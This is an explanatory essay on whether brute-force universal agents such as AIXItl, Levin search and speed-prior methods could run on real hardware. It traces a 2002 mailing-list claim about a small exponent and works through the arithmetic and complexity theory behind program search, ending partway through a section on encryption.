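# Can brute-force universal agents be made tractable for human-level AI on silicon?

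## The claim that a universal agent could run on ordinary hardware

A universal agent is a theoretical design for an artificial intelligence that can do well in any environment a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, introduced the best-known design, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI needs infinite computation, but a cut-down version, AIXItl, needs only a finite amount. AIXItl is guaranteed to do at least as well as any program up to a chosen length and running time. It does this by trying all of those programs, and each extra bit of permitted length doubles their number. Whether anyone could reduce the computation enough to achieve human-level intelligence on real computers depends on the size of an exponent, which people have disagreed about since at least 2002.

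### The exchange of November 2002

The disagreement surfaced on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, as people do. Ben Goertzel, who was building an AGI system, had written that there is a general problem of intelligence but that nobody can solve it without infinite computational resources. James Rogers, another builder on the list, asked what infinite resources had to do with it. Goertzel replied that, according to Hutter's work, if intelligence is defined as maximizing any given quantity while interacting with an environment, AIXItl will provably match every program up to length L, to within a constant factor and an added constant. But he said those constants reflect the work of trying every other program before finding the best one, so AIXItl is not a good way to build anything.

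Goertzel also sketched a simple relative of AIXItl. The system stores its past internal states and sensory input. A supervising program searches by brute force through all programs shorter than L for the one with the best expected score on that record, installs it as the main program, and later repeats the search. Goertzel concluded that if one accepts this kind of definition of intelligence, building AGI is basically a matter of saving space and time.

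The reply's writer accepted the mathematics and thought that Hutter's work implies an ugly tractability problem, but one that is less bad than it looks on paper. In the writer's view, the exponent can in practice be much smaller than most people believe, small enough for "at least human-level AGI on silicon (my estimate)", although growth "does hit a ramp sooner than later".

*AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, an excerpt from the thread on Hutter's website, gives the reply without a name or date. Rogers probably wrote it, since Goertzel had addressed his explanation to Rogers, the reply reads as an answer to that explanation, and Rogers made closely related claims under his own name ten months later. This attribution is an inference, because no signed copy has come to light. Earlier in the thread, Rogers had called Hutter's work subtly misleading in some of its implicit assumptions but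 said he was not at liberty to explain why. If he wrote the reply, he gave the list his estimate without the reasoning behind it.

### The terms of the dispute

A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program. A laptop is one, except that its memory is finite. It can play chess or run a spreadsheet, depending on the bits loaded into it. Every computable behaviour therefore corresponds to some string of bits. *Program length*, written l, is the number of bits in a program written for one fixed universal machine. For example, the Python program `print(7)` has eight characters, so its length is 64 bits at eight bits per character.

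The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, which Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, describes as the object's shortest effective description length. A million digits that run 194719471947… take up eight million bits when stored at eight bits each. The line `print("1947"*250000)` produces the same digits with 20 characters, so on a machine that runs Python their complexity is at most 160 bits. A million rolls of a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have no description much shorter than 3.3 million bits, because the rolls are independent and each carries about 3.3 bits of information.

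The *universal prior* turns this preference for short programs into probabilities by giving a hypothesis whose program is l bits long the weight 2^(−l), so each added bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the field, defined this prior in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* as the probability distribution over the outputs of a universal computer with random input. If coin flips supply the input, they produce a given 10-bit program once in 1,024 attempts on average and a given 13-bit program once in 8,192, so the shorter hypothesis starts with eight times the weight. According to Vitányi, this single distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

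*AIXI* adds decisions to the predictions. Decision theory already solves the problem of acting rationally in an uncertain world if the agent knows the true probabilities, as Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out. An agent in an unknown world doesn't know them, and AIXI puts the universal prior in their place. At each step it picks the action a that maximizes

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(q, a)

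where the sum runs over every program q that reproduces the agent's history so far, ℓ(q) is the length of q, and V(q, a) is the total future reward if q is the real environment and the agent takes action a now and sticks to the same rule afterwards. Suppose there are two buttons, and the left one has paid a coin on each of three presses. A 10-bit program on which left always pays fits this history. So does a 13-bit program on which left pays three times and only right pays from then on. If these were the only candidates, their weights would stand at eight to one. For the next press AIXI would expect 8/9 of a coin from the left button and 1/9 from the right, and it would press left.

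The real sum has infinitely many terms, and no general method can tell which programs will ever finish. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI is not only incomputable but not even limit computable, which means that no algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choices. They also found a limit-computable version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward. In *AIXI*, Yudkowsky and Muhia compare the agent to the perfect rolling sphere of physics, an unrealistic case that a student has to picture before going on to harder ones.

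*AIXItl* is the computable version of AIXI. It considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most time t per decision, and it treats them as candidate decision-makers rather than as hypotheses about the world, as AIXI does. There are eight possible three-bit strings and sixteen four-bit strings, and the number doubles with each additional bit. The lecture notes *AIXI and universal intelligence* give the running time as proportional to 2^l · t.

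*Brute force* means testing candidates one by one without using failures to decide what to try next. A combination lock with four wheels has 10,000 possible codes, and a thief using brute force may have to try them all, because each wrong code rules out only itself. If the same lock clicks whenever a wheel is in the right place, the thief can solve one wheel at a time and needs at most 40 attempts.

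### What Rogers added in 2003

In September 2003 Rogers wrote two long posts to SL4, another AI mailing list. *Progress, and One road or many to AI?* (Rogers, 2003) described his system as a highly scalable engine for Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with the universal prior. He conceded that the memory such engines need grows exponentially with the complexity of the system they encode, but wrote that the "effective exponent" shrinks as a function of the entropy of the data. Entropy here measures how unpredictable the data are. English text has much lower entropy than random letters because a reader can often guess the next letter. Rogers did not say outright that low entropy is the favourable case, but he almost certainly meant this, because in his second post truly random data give his method its worst result.

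Rogers reported that the engine now "converged" on essentially every body of text where it should, including English, at a level comparable to human capability. He had just rewritten it from Python into C++, which made it at least a thousand times faster on his development machine, a 533 MHz G4, and cut its memory use to at most a tenth. The convergence on language became clear only with the extra memory, and memory was still the main limit. This fits what he had argued two years before in *Solomonoff vs Bayes* (Rogers, 2001), that a predictor with too little memory can do worse than a coin flip.

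Rogers (2003) used "convergence" to mean that memory per stored character falls as the data accumulate. His example in *Pattern representation and Solomonoff* is a stream of digits that repeats "1947" a thousand times, then another random group of four digits a thousand times, and so on through a thousand groups. Then the whole sequence starts over. One full pass is four million characters long.

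A program that stores the characters as they arrive needs four million units of memory per pass. A program with a statistical model of four-character groups stores one reference in place of each group, which takes one million units plus the overhead of the model. Rogers's approach also models the references, then the references to those, and so on. He put its memory at N log DATA plus overhead, where N is the number of different groups and DATA is the number of characters. With a base-2 logarithm, that is about 22,000 units for the first pass, before overhead, and the second pass adds almost nothing. On a machine with room for three million units, the layered model fits easily, but a program that stores every character runs out of memory before the sequence starts over, so it can't detect the larger regularity.

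This shows convincingly that a good representation can reveal patterns that a poor one has no room for, but not that a search through all programs needs few resources. Rogers describes the layered model as saving memory by finding repetition, and repetition inside repetition. The digits of π also come from a short program, but they don't repeat, so a scheme that stores recurring groups couldn't compress them. A true Solomonoff inductor has to give every program its due weight, including the one for π. Leaving most programs out is a sensible way to save memory, as memory-efficient mixtures over restricted classes of models do, but the guarantee then covers only the programs that remain. Any exponential growth in resource use would appear in the overhead term, which Rogers described as "complex and exponential, but minor in some cases". At the end of the post, he admitted that he might have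 got that term wrong for his own method.

His two posts include no compression figures and no estimate of the hardware that human-level intelligence would need. He said the layered approach existed only in the mathematics of algorithmic information theory and in his code. No published code or results from the engine are known, so his own statement is the only support for the claim of human-comparable convergence.

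In 2004 a J. Andrew Rogers, probably the same man writing from a different address, was more cautious on another list. In *Structure of AI*, Rogers (2004) called the system that follows directly from the theory "utterly intractable", mostly because of universal induction, and said that nobody had yet described a useful and tractable approximation in the literature. If he also wrote the 2002 reply, he presumably meant that some more efficient related system would run on silicon, not AIXItl as Hutter defines it.

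### Three quantities that go by the name of exponent

Part of the difficulty is that "the exponent" can refer to at least three things, and a small value means something different for each.

One reading of the claim is that the program length l in 2^l is small, meaning that a program for human-level intelligence is short. If that program had only 40 bits, exhaustive search would be enough, since about a trillion tests would cover every string of that length.

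It can also be the *effective exponent* c in 2^(cl), where 2^(cl) is the number of candidates that the search actually has to test. Blind enumeration has c = 1. A search that can skip most strings without running them has a lower c, and the effect is enormous. A program of 100 bits is tiny, about twelve characters of text, shorter than the line that printed the 1947 digits. These figures are plain arithmetic, at a billion tests per second:

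| Effective exponent c | Candidates for a 100-bit program | Time needed | Longest program within 2^60 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 | about 40 trillion years | 60 bits |
| 0.3 | 2^30 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 | about one second | 200 bits |

A seemingly modest reduction in c can shorten a search from thousands of times the present age of the universe to almost no time. The last column is less encouraging. A fixed budget of 2^60 tests, roughly 10^18, reaches programs of 60/c bits, so cutting c from 1 to 0.3 lets the search reach programs only a little over three times as long. Beyond that length, the number of candidates keeps doubling. At 1,000 bits, the search with c = 0.3 has 2^300 candidates, or about 2 × 10^90. Perhaps this is the "ramp" in the 2002 reply.

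Both c and l also depend on the program encoding. If valid programs use only 32 of the 256 possible eight-bit characters, there are 2^40 candidate programs of eight characters, each 64 bits long. A search that skips invalid characters then has c = 0.625. Encoding each character in five bits would give l = 40 and c = 1 for the same search. The product cl determines the amount of work, so a low c is impressive only if the encoding is compact.

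Finally, the exponent can describe how memory grows, which is what Rogers wrote about in 2003. He equated convergence with an "exponent < 1", which most naturally means that memory grows as a power of the amount of data. With a power of 0.5, a million characters would take only a thousand units of memory. In a program search, however, an effective exponent of 0.5 still means that every two added bits double the work.

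Low memory use also does not imply a fast search. Brute force is slow, yet it needs hardly any memory beyond what the candidates use while they run, because it keeps only the current candidate and the best one so far. An engine that stores English compactly may therefore be no faster at finding an arbitrary 100-bit program, and Rogers's reports of convergence, even if accurate in every detail, are very weak evidence about c.

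Rogers's statements about memory are also hard to reconcile. In *Intelligence scaling* (2001), he said that a linear increase in memory or neurons yields an exponential increase in the size of the model an intelligence can handle. By 2003 he said that the memory needed grows exponentially with complexity, so each doubling of memory would add only a fixed amount of complexity. Both claims could be true if "size" in 2001 meant the number of distinct states a model can represent, because each extra bit of memory doubles that number. But Rogers did not say so, and the two claims imply very different gains from better hardware.

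### What would have to be true

The claim becomes testable once it includes the cost of trying each candidate. Let k be the number of operations needed to test one program and B the number of operations that someone can afford. The search is feasible if

2^(cl) · k ≤ B

or, in base-2 logarithms, if cl + log₂ k ≤ log₂ B. The right-hand side is the *search budget in bits*, and one more bit of budget means twice as much computation. Whatever the search has to keep in memory must fit as well.

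Testing a candidate for human-level intelligence takes much longer than trying a code on a lock, because the candidate has to run long enough, and on varied enough tasks, to show whether it is any good. A search can discard hopeless programs early, but it has to keep running the promising ones and any that learn slowly and perform badly at first.

Suppose the budget is 2^80 operations, about 1.2 × 10^24, and one test takes 2^40, about a trillion. That allows 2^40 tests, so the product cl can be at most 40. Blind enumeration could then cover programs of up to 40 bits, and a search with c = 0.3 could reach 133 bits, or about 17 characters of text. If the program for human-level intelligence had, for illustration, a million bits (125 kilobytes), c could be no higher than 0.00004. Adding 25,000 bits to the program would then only double the number of candidates to test. Such a search would need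 nearly complete information about where good programs lie, either built in or acquired along the way, so it would no longer be brute force.

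## Why the cost of searching programs doubles with each bit

A search with no information about where good programs lie has to divide its time among all programs. Levin search adds little overhead, but its running time still doubles with each bit added to the length of the program it is looking for. Later designs, including AIXItl, shift this exponential growth in computation elsewhere, but none eliminates it.

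### Levin search

In 1973, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin announced the guarantee behind the method in a two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems*. He considered problems of the form "given x, find a y that passes a certain test", where the test runs fast. Finding a divisor of a large number is one example, since a single division checks any proposed answer. Levin stated that every such problem has an algorithm with the best possible running time, up to a constant factor and an added amount that grows only polynomially with the length of x. He gave no proof, which was usual in Russian papers of the time, according to *The Levin Translation* (2024), a blog post whose writer used an AI model to translate the paper into English.

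*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a search in which a computer runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of its time. The computer tests each answer a program prints and stops at the first one that passes, so nobody has to know beforehand which program will succeed. If some program of l bits finds a solution in t steps, including the test, the search takes at most 2^l · t steps, because that program gets one step in every 2^l.

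The fractions must not add up to more than one. They never do if no program's code begins with another program's complete code, just as no telephone number begins with another complete number.

A computer can also search in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits from the beginning for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is the program's length in bits, so each program gets twice as many steps as in the previous phase. The restarts make the search at most four times as long.

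Suppose the task is to find a divisor of 8,051, and suppose there are only four programs:

| Program | Code | Method | Steps needed | Succeeds in phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | loops forever without printing anything | – | never |
| B | 10 | tries 2, 3, 4 and so on | 82 | 9 |
| C | 110 | looks for a difference of two squares | 6 | 6 |
| D | 111 | tries 8,050, 8,049 and so on | 7,954 | 16 |

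Program C uses a trick from Fermat. It takes the square root of 8,051 and rounds it up to 90, squares 90 to get 8,100, and subtracts 8,051 to get 49. It then takes the square root of 49, which is 7, and subtracts 7 from 90 to get 83. The sixth step confirms that 83 divides 8,051.

Phases 1 to 5 take 1, 3, 8, 16 and 32 steps and produce nothing. In phase 6 the computer spends 32 steps on A and 16 on B, and then C finishes on its sixth step. The total is 114 steps, while someone who knew that C was the right program would need six. If the programs ran truly in parallel, C would get every eighth step and finish by step 48.

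If C's code had four bits instead of three, C would not get six steps until phase 7, and the search would take about twice as long. But a four-bit version that needed only three steps would finish in phase 6 again. So one more bit of length costs exactly as much as doubling the running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, express this trade through Levin's measure Kt. The cost of a program is

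l + log₂ t

and the Kt of an output is the lowest cost of any program that prints it. In the example, B costs 8.4, C costs 5.6 and D costs 16.0, and rounding up gives the phase in which each succeeds. A program that is ten bits longer than its rival wins if it runs more than 1,024 times faster.

The numbers in the example are small because its machine has all four methods built in. In Python, the loop in program B is `next(d for d in range(2,n) if n%d<1)`, which has 36 characters, or 288 bits at eight bits each. At that length the guarantee is 2^288 · 82 steps, and 2^288 is about 5 × 10^86. A more compact language would reduce this greatly, but trial division is one of the simplest useful programs.

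Levin's theorem still holds, because 2^288 is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the number to be factored. Hutter warns against trusting this kind of statement, noting that 10^42 also counts as a constant in the usual notation. His paper describes a variant called SIMPLE, in which the first program in a list gets every second step, the second program gets every second step of what is left, and so on, in the order 1213121412… A ten-bit program comes after the thousandth place in a list ordered by length, so SIMPLE gives it less than one step in 2^1000, while Levin search gives it one in 1,024. Yet SIMPLE is also optimal up to a constant, because Levin search is itself a program in the list and SIMPLE eventually runs it.

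Levin search also needs a fast test for candidate solutions. *On Optimal Inverters*, a survey of these algorithms, states explicitly that the bound on the search's running time includes checking solutions as well as finding them. If no solution exists, the search never stops. Hutter's example of a problem without a fast test is matrix multiplication. As far as he knew in 2002, checking a product took about as long as computing it by the best known method, and Levin search would have to run a huge number of such checks.

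Tasks with an element of chance are harder still, because one success may be luck. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the steps needed to find a good enough solution, including the steps spent checking it. When a task has random elements, the measure adds a term for the repetitions needed to confirm a result with a given confidence. Human-level intelligence is surely an extreme case. Hutter lists reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, among the problems that do not fit Levin's form.

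In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) examines whether the dependence on program length could be less than exponential for three of Levin's results, including optimal search.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

In the same 2002 paper, Hutter presented his own algorithm, in which 2^l no longer multiplies the solution's running time. It works for any formally specified problem, and the specification can be, for example, a slow program known to be correct. Given an input, the algorithm runs three processes side by side.

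The first process gets 10% of the computer's time and goes through all proofs in a formal system of logic. Whenever it finds a proof that a program always gives the same result as the specification and never exceeds a certain time bound, it adds the program and its bound to a list. The second uses another 10% to compute those bounds for the given input. It divides its time as in Levin search, giving less to longer programs and longer bounds, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far. The third uses the remaining 80% to run that program for one step, then two, then four, and so on, starting over each time with whichever program then has the lowest bound. The first result to appear is the answer, and it needs no test because a proof has already guaranteed it.

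For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t + d · s + c

where t is the proven time bound of p for this input, s is the time it takes to compute that bound, and d and c are constants that depend on p but not on the input.

The factor 5 comes from the restarts and the 80% share. In the worst case, a round ends just before the program would have finished, and the next round is up to twice as long as needed. All rounds together then take up to 4t steps, and dividing by 0.8 gives 5t.

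For large enough matrices, Hutter's algorithm is provably at most about five times slower than any multiplication method, including those not yet discovered, that has a proof of correctness and an easily computed time bound.

The price sits in the constants. Hutter puts d at 40 · 2^(l + b), where l is the length of the program and b the length of its time bound. If the shortest proof has m bits, c is about

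80 · 2^m · m²

because the first process may have to check every proof of up to m bits, and each check takes time proportional to m². For a proof of 100 bits this comes to roughly 10^36 steps, even if the unstated constant in the checking time is one. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second would need more than 30 billion years. And 100 bits is only twelve characters, far too few for any proof of interest.

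The constant c stops mattering only when t is about as large as c. With a 100-bit proof, the factor of five therefore applies only to inputs so large that even the fastest program needs about 10^36 steps. On smaller inputs, the search may well find the proof too late to help. Until then, the computer spends most of its time running slower programs, starting with the one that served as the specification. An algorithm can therefore be optimal in the long run but useless on every input that anyone will ever have. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and says they somewhat spoil the practical use of the algorithm.

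He also suggests three remedies. If the same function is needed many times, the computer can keep its list of proven programs and incur c only once. A good theorem prover could replace the blind listing of proofs, which would reduce the work considerably but mean giving up brute force. More speculatively, he proposes using special proofs that a computer can check exponentially faster, which he thinks might reduce both constants to their logarithms. That seems doubtful, because in his own derivation of c, checking accounts only for the factor m². The factor 2^m is the number of candidate proofs, which faster checking doesn't reduce.

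Hutter writes that the theorem is no help for poorly specified problems. Intelligence seems to be such a problem. AIXI specifies it precisely, but no program computes AIXI, so the first process has nothing to find.

### AIXItl

Running all programs and using the best one is an old idea. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter compared it to typing monkeys, one of whom eventually produces Shakespeare. He wrote that the hard part is picking out the program with the best output in limited time.

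An obvious way to make AIXI computable is to keep its design and admit only hypotheses of up to l bits that run for at most t steps. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter works out what this would cost. The agent has to consider every sequence of actions and perceptions up to its planning horizon, so the time per decision is about

(number of actions × number of perceptions)^h · 2^l · t

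for a horizon of h steps. With only two possible actions, two possible perceptions and a horizon of 20, the first factor is 4^20, or 2^40, so planning costs as much as 40 extra bits of program. The reward for all this work is small. The resulting agent provably competes only with others that plan by brute force, and Hutter notes that a chess program of that kind plays very poorly in any reasonable time.

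AIXItl avoids this planning cost by treating each program as a complete decision-maker, which can plan in any way it likes or not at all. In every cycle a program has to output an action together with an estimate of the future reward. AIXItl then takes the action that comes with the highest estimate. This would fail at once if estimates could be too high, because a worthless program that always printed the largest possible number would win every time. AIXItl therefore admits only programs with a proof that their estimate never exceeds the true expected reward, as calculated with the universal prior. The full procedure is:

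1. Write out all strings of m bits, read each one as a proof, and keep every program that one of them proves never to overestimate.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history so far. If it has not answered after t steps, stop it and set its estimate to zero.
4. Carry out the action with the highest estimate, receive the next perception and reward, and go back to step 3.

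The first two steps happen only once and take time proportional to m² · 2^m. After that, each cycle takes time proportional to 2^l · t. The set-up takes far longer than a cycle, although people usually quote only the time per cycle. A proof about a program has to include a description of that program, so m must be greater than l, and Hutter expects it to be much greater. If a program had 40 bits, ran for a million steps and needed a proof of 400 bits, each cycle would take about 10^18 steps and the set-up about 4 × 10^125.

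This matters for the 2002 claim because, even if a program for human-level intelligence turned out to be very short, AIXItl itself would remain out of reach. The computation it needs depends mainly on the length of a proof. The simpler system that Goertzel sketched on the mailing list avoids this computation because it needs no proofs, but it has no proven guarantee and still has to search 2^l programs.

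AIXItl's theorem covers only programs with a proof of at most m bits, so its guarantee is narrower than Goertzel's summary, which says that AIXItl matches every program up to a given length. The theorem also ranks programs by the reward they estimate, not the reward they earn. A program that acts brilliantly but can't justify a high estimate may therefore rank below a mediocre one that can. Hutter concedes this. He doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a program could produce good actions without some process of justifying them, but he accepts that turning the justification into a reward estimate might take unreasonably long.

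Another difficulty is that control can pass to a different program in every cycle. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through. A program that has steered towards a situation it handles well may lose control before it can benefit.

Hutter sees a similarity between AIXItl and human thinking, since people also think of several possible reactions, estimate the consequences of each within a limited time, and choose the best. He considers AIXItl inferior because its estimates need rigorous proof, it finds the proofs by blind exhaustive search, and it checks every behaviour of up to l bits. In his view, this makes it inferior only in computation time, not in the quality of what it does. But the question here is entirely about computation time, and Hutter's assessment of that matches Goertzel's.

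*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a survey of the field, also judges a running time of t · 2^l impossible in practice, on the grounds that l would have to grow without limit for AIXItl to reproduce AIXI. That is true, but it does not establish the conclusion, because human-level intelligence does not require reproducing AIXI. For human-level intelligence, l only has to match the length of the shortest program that achieves it, and that program also needs an accompanying proof.

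### Speed priors

AIXItl accounts for running time crudely, through the cut-off t. It excludes programs that need more than t steps and treats the rest equally, however long they take. The original AIXI ignores time. Hutter illustrates this with RSA encryption, where a very short program could in principle decrypt a message by finding the prime factors of the public key. AIXI would quickly learn to do this. AIXItl could too in theory, given enough set-up time, but Hutter says that no practical amount would be enough.

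A *speed prior* gives a program less weight the longer it is and the longer it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002, and Filan and colleagues added a second and calculated how much computation each requires. In Schmidhuber's version, a program of l bits that runs for t steps has weight 2^(−2l)/t, up to a constant factor. In the newer version, the weight is 2^(−l)/t, which is the program's weight under the universal prior divided by its running time.

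Suppose a 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps and a 13-bit program that takes 10 steps both reproduce the data. The universal prior favours the shorter program by eight to one. The newer speed prior favours the longer program by 12.5 to one, because that program is a hundred times faster and its three extra bits reduce its weight only by a factor of eight. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the extra bits reduce its weight by a factor of 64, so it leads by about 1.6 to one.

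Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable to any desired accuracy. Filan and colleagues proved these upper limits on the time needed for n bits of data:

| Speed prior | Any data | Data that some program generates in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's | exponential in n | polynomial in n |
| Filan and colleagues' | doubly exponential in n | exponential in n |

They also showed that no method can compute either prior in polynomial time for all data. If one could, a short program could use it to generate, in polynomial time, a sequence in which every bit is the one to which the prior assigns the lower probability. On any sequence that a short program can generate in polynomial time, a predictor based on either prior makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. But the predictor would be wrong about every bit of this sequence,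 which is a contradiction. The argument applies well beyond speed priors, because any method that learns to predict everything in some class of computations must itself take more computation than the members of that class.

The most encouraging entry in the table, the polynomial one, describes growth with the amount of data for one fixed generating program. In the proof, the number of steps is roughly 4^l times that program's running time, divided by the permitted error, where l is the program's length in bits. Each added bit therefore quadruples the limit, and at 40 bits the factor 4^l is about 10^24. The newer prior's error bounds also cover data with random elements, so it predicts better in that sense, but its limit is doubly exponential in program length.

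Speed priors are therefore a sensible way to deal with slow programs, but they don't help with long ones. They make it pointless to wait for a tiny program that would run for a billion years. They don't indicate which of the fast programs is right.

### A variant without a length limit

AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits, and somebody has to choose l in advance. In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2018) proposed an agent called UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI) that has no such limit. Like AIXI, it weighs models of the environment, but its models are programs in a language in which every program finishes, so it needs no time limit on individual programs either.

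There are infinitely many such programs, so UCAI can't run them all. It calculates the value of each action digit by digit, starting with the programs that carry the most weight, and stops once one action is certain to have the highest value. For example, it can choose the left button once all the untried programs together have too little weight to reverse that button's lead. An exact tie would make the calculation run forever. Katayama prevents ties by changing every program's weight by a tiny random amount, which makes the agent computable with probability one.

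Katayama presents this automatic skipping of longer programs as UCAI's main advantage, and it may save a lot of computation when the decision is easy. He admits that the saving is unpredictable because it depends on the history. When the decision is close, the agent has to consider longer programs, whose number grows exponentially with length. UCAI also has to simulate the environment many times at every step to compare possible futures, which AIXItl avoids.

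UCAI can represent a wider range of environments than AIXItl, but it is not faster. Even the comparison of range is loose, because Katayama treats the programs in AIXItl as models of the environment, whereas in Hutter's final design they make the decisions. The 2022 survey concludes that UCAI has the same problem with computation time. Katayama's proofs don't contradict this, since they show that the calculation ends but set no useful limit on how long it takes.

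### The doubling in figures

The table below gives the number of strings of l bits and the work needed to test them all, first at one operation per string and then at 10^12. The figures are plain arithmetic. One operation is an unrealistic minimum, since a computer can hardly even write down a string in one operation. Using a trillion operations per test increases the total work about as much as making the program 40 bits longer.

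| Program length l | Candidates, or operations at one per candidate | Operations at 10^12 per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits (3 characters) | 1.7 × 10^7 | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| 40 bits (5 characters) | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 60 bits (7.5 characters) | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^30 |
| 90 bits (about 11 characters) | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^39 |
| 1,000 bits (125 characters) | 1.1 × 10^301 | 1.1 × 10^313 |

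## What theory says about a smaller exponent

The doubling in these figures comes from trying every string, and nobody has proved that a program search must do that. How much a better method could lower the exponent depends mainly on what information it can get from failed candidates and on how many different programs would work.

### Pass-or-fail tests

Suppose that exactly one of the 2^l strings of length l passes a test, that each string is equally likely to be the one, and that a failure reveals only that the tested string is wrong. Every method gets only failures until it succeeds, so it has nothing to adapt to, and its order of testing might as well be fixed in advance. The right string is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so the average is (2^l + 1)/2 tests. Making random choices amounts to picking one of these orders at random, which doesn't lower the average. For 40-bit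 strings, the average is about 550 billion tests.

In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter used a similar argument to play down AIXItl's optimality. If all candidates are equally promising and a failed candidate gives no information about the others, a search can only try them in some order, with repeats making it worse, so brute force is the best method because there is no alternative. The commenter called these assumptions ridiculous for real problems, where there is plenty of information about where solutions lie.

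The assumption fails whenever a test returns a score instead of just pass or fail, as the clicking lock does. It also fails if the search can read programs as well as run them. A search that sees an endless loop at the start of one program can reject every program that begins that way without running any of them. The lower bound therefore applies only to methods that run programs without reading them.

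### Many programs for one output

`print(7)` and `print(3+4)` produce the same output, and so do countless longer programs. One might hope that this redundancy makes an output much easier to hit than its shortest program suggests. For a single exact output, Levin's coding theorem rules this out, up to a constant factor. Let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and let m(x) be the combined weight, under the universal prior, of all programs that print x. Then

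2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ C · 2^(−K(x))

where C depends on the universal machine but not on x. Someone who generates programs by flipping coins needs 1/m(x) attempts on average to get x, so the cost still doubles with each bit of K(x).

To see why, suppose that the shortest program for x had 100,000 bits but that all programs for x together had a weight of 2^(−60,000). A bookkeeping program could then run all programs side by side, add up the weight behind each output, and give each output a code whose length matches its weight. The code for x would have about 60,000 bits. The bookkeeping program might add a few thousand more, so the two together would form a program for x much shorter than 100,000 bits, which contradicts the assumption. The length of the bookkeeping program roughly determines C. Redundancy could therefore save a search at most a few thousand bits on such a machine, however long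 the program.

The bookkeeping takes far too long for the argument to carry over directly to programs with a time limit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) reports that a time-limited coding theorem holds if a large class of hard problems is easy on average. Without that assumption, it reports one only for a variant in which programs can also read a random string.

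### Many outputs for one task

A search for human-level intelligence can stop at any program that is good enough, not just the shortest, as a commenter on LessWrong noted. The expected number of random trials is therefore the inverse of the *solution mass*, the total prior probability of all such programs.

Suppose a program has 1,000 bits, of which 950 are free, perhaps because they encode numbers whose exact values hardly matter. Then 2^950 of the 2^1000 strings pass, or one in 2^50, and random trials find a solution after about 1.1 × 10^15 attempts. At a billion tests per second, that takes 13 days. The effective exponent is 0.05, even though the search is blind. Someone who knew which bits were free could search only the other 50, but random trials get the same benefit without this knowledge.

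This is consistent with the coding theorem, because each individual solution may still be just as hard to find. The same commenter gave the example of random sequences, which have the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity but are trivial to produce. A particular sequence of 1,000 coin flips will practically never come up again, but anyone who can use any random sequence can get one by flipping a coin.

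Nobody knows the solution mass of human-level agents. Even if the brains of all eight billion people alive today counted as separate solutions, their number alone, about 2^33, would shorten the search by only 33 bits. The length of the search depends on the proportion of programs that work, and measuring a tiny proportion by sampling takes about as many trials as finding a solution. If a trillion random programs all failed, this would show with 95% confidence only that the solution mass is below three in a trillion. A working program of l bits would prove that the mass is at least 2^(−l), which is reassuring only if l is small.

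### If P equals NP

*P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. *NP* is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question, but most researchers expect that they are not.

Finding short programs is a problem of this kind. The question is whether some program of at most s bits prints a given string x within t steps, and checking a proposed program means running it for t steps. If P equals NP, a computer could therefore answer the question in polynomial time. It could also find the program one bit at a time, by determining whether a suitable program begins with 0 and then settling each later bit in the same way. Finding a 1,000-bit program would take about 1,000 of these yes-or-no questions,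 instead of tests of up to 2^1000 candidate programs.

The same reasoning applies to any property that a computer can check quickly, such as a good score on a fixed set of simulated tasks. So no one has proved that program search must take exponential time. But a polynomial-time search could still be impractical. If each question took n^20 steps, that would be 10^60 steps for n = 1,000.

Finding short programs could be easy even if P does not equal NP. Goldberg and colleagues list as an open problem whether a fast method for computing time-limited complexity would imply that P equals NP. But *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that learning programs is NP-hard, so a fast learning method that always worked would yield fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP.

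NP-hardness concerns the worst case, but the 2002 reply was about what happens in practice. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described a hypothetical world, Heuristica, in which some NP problems are hard in the worst case but fast algorithms solve almost every instance that arises. Nobody has ruled out that we live in it. If we do, the tractability problem is less severe in practice than NP-hardness suggests, but secure encryption is impossible.

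### What encryption implies

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example, since no one knows a fast way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. Secure private-key encryption is possible if and only if one-way functions exist.

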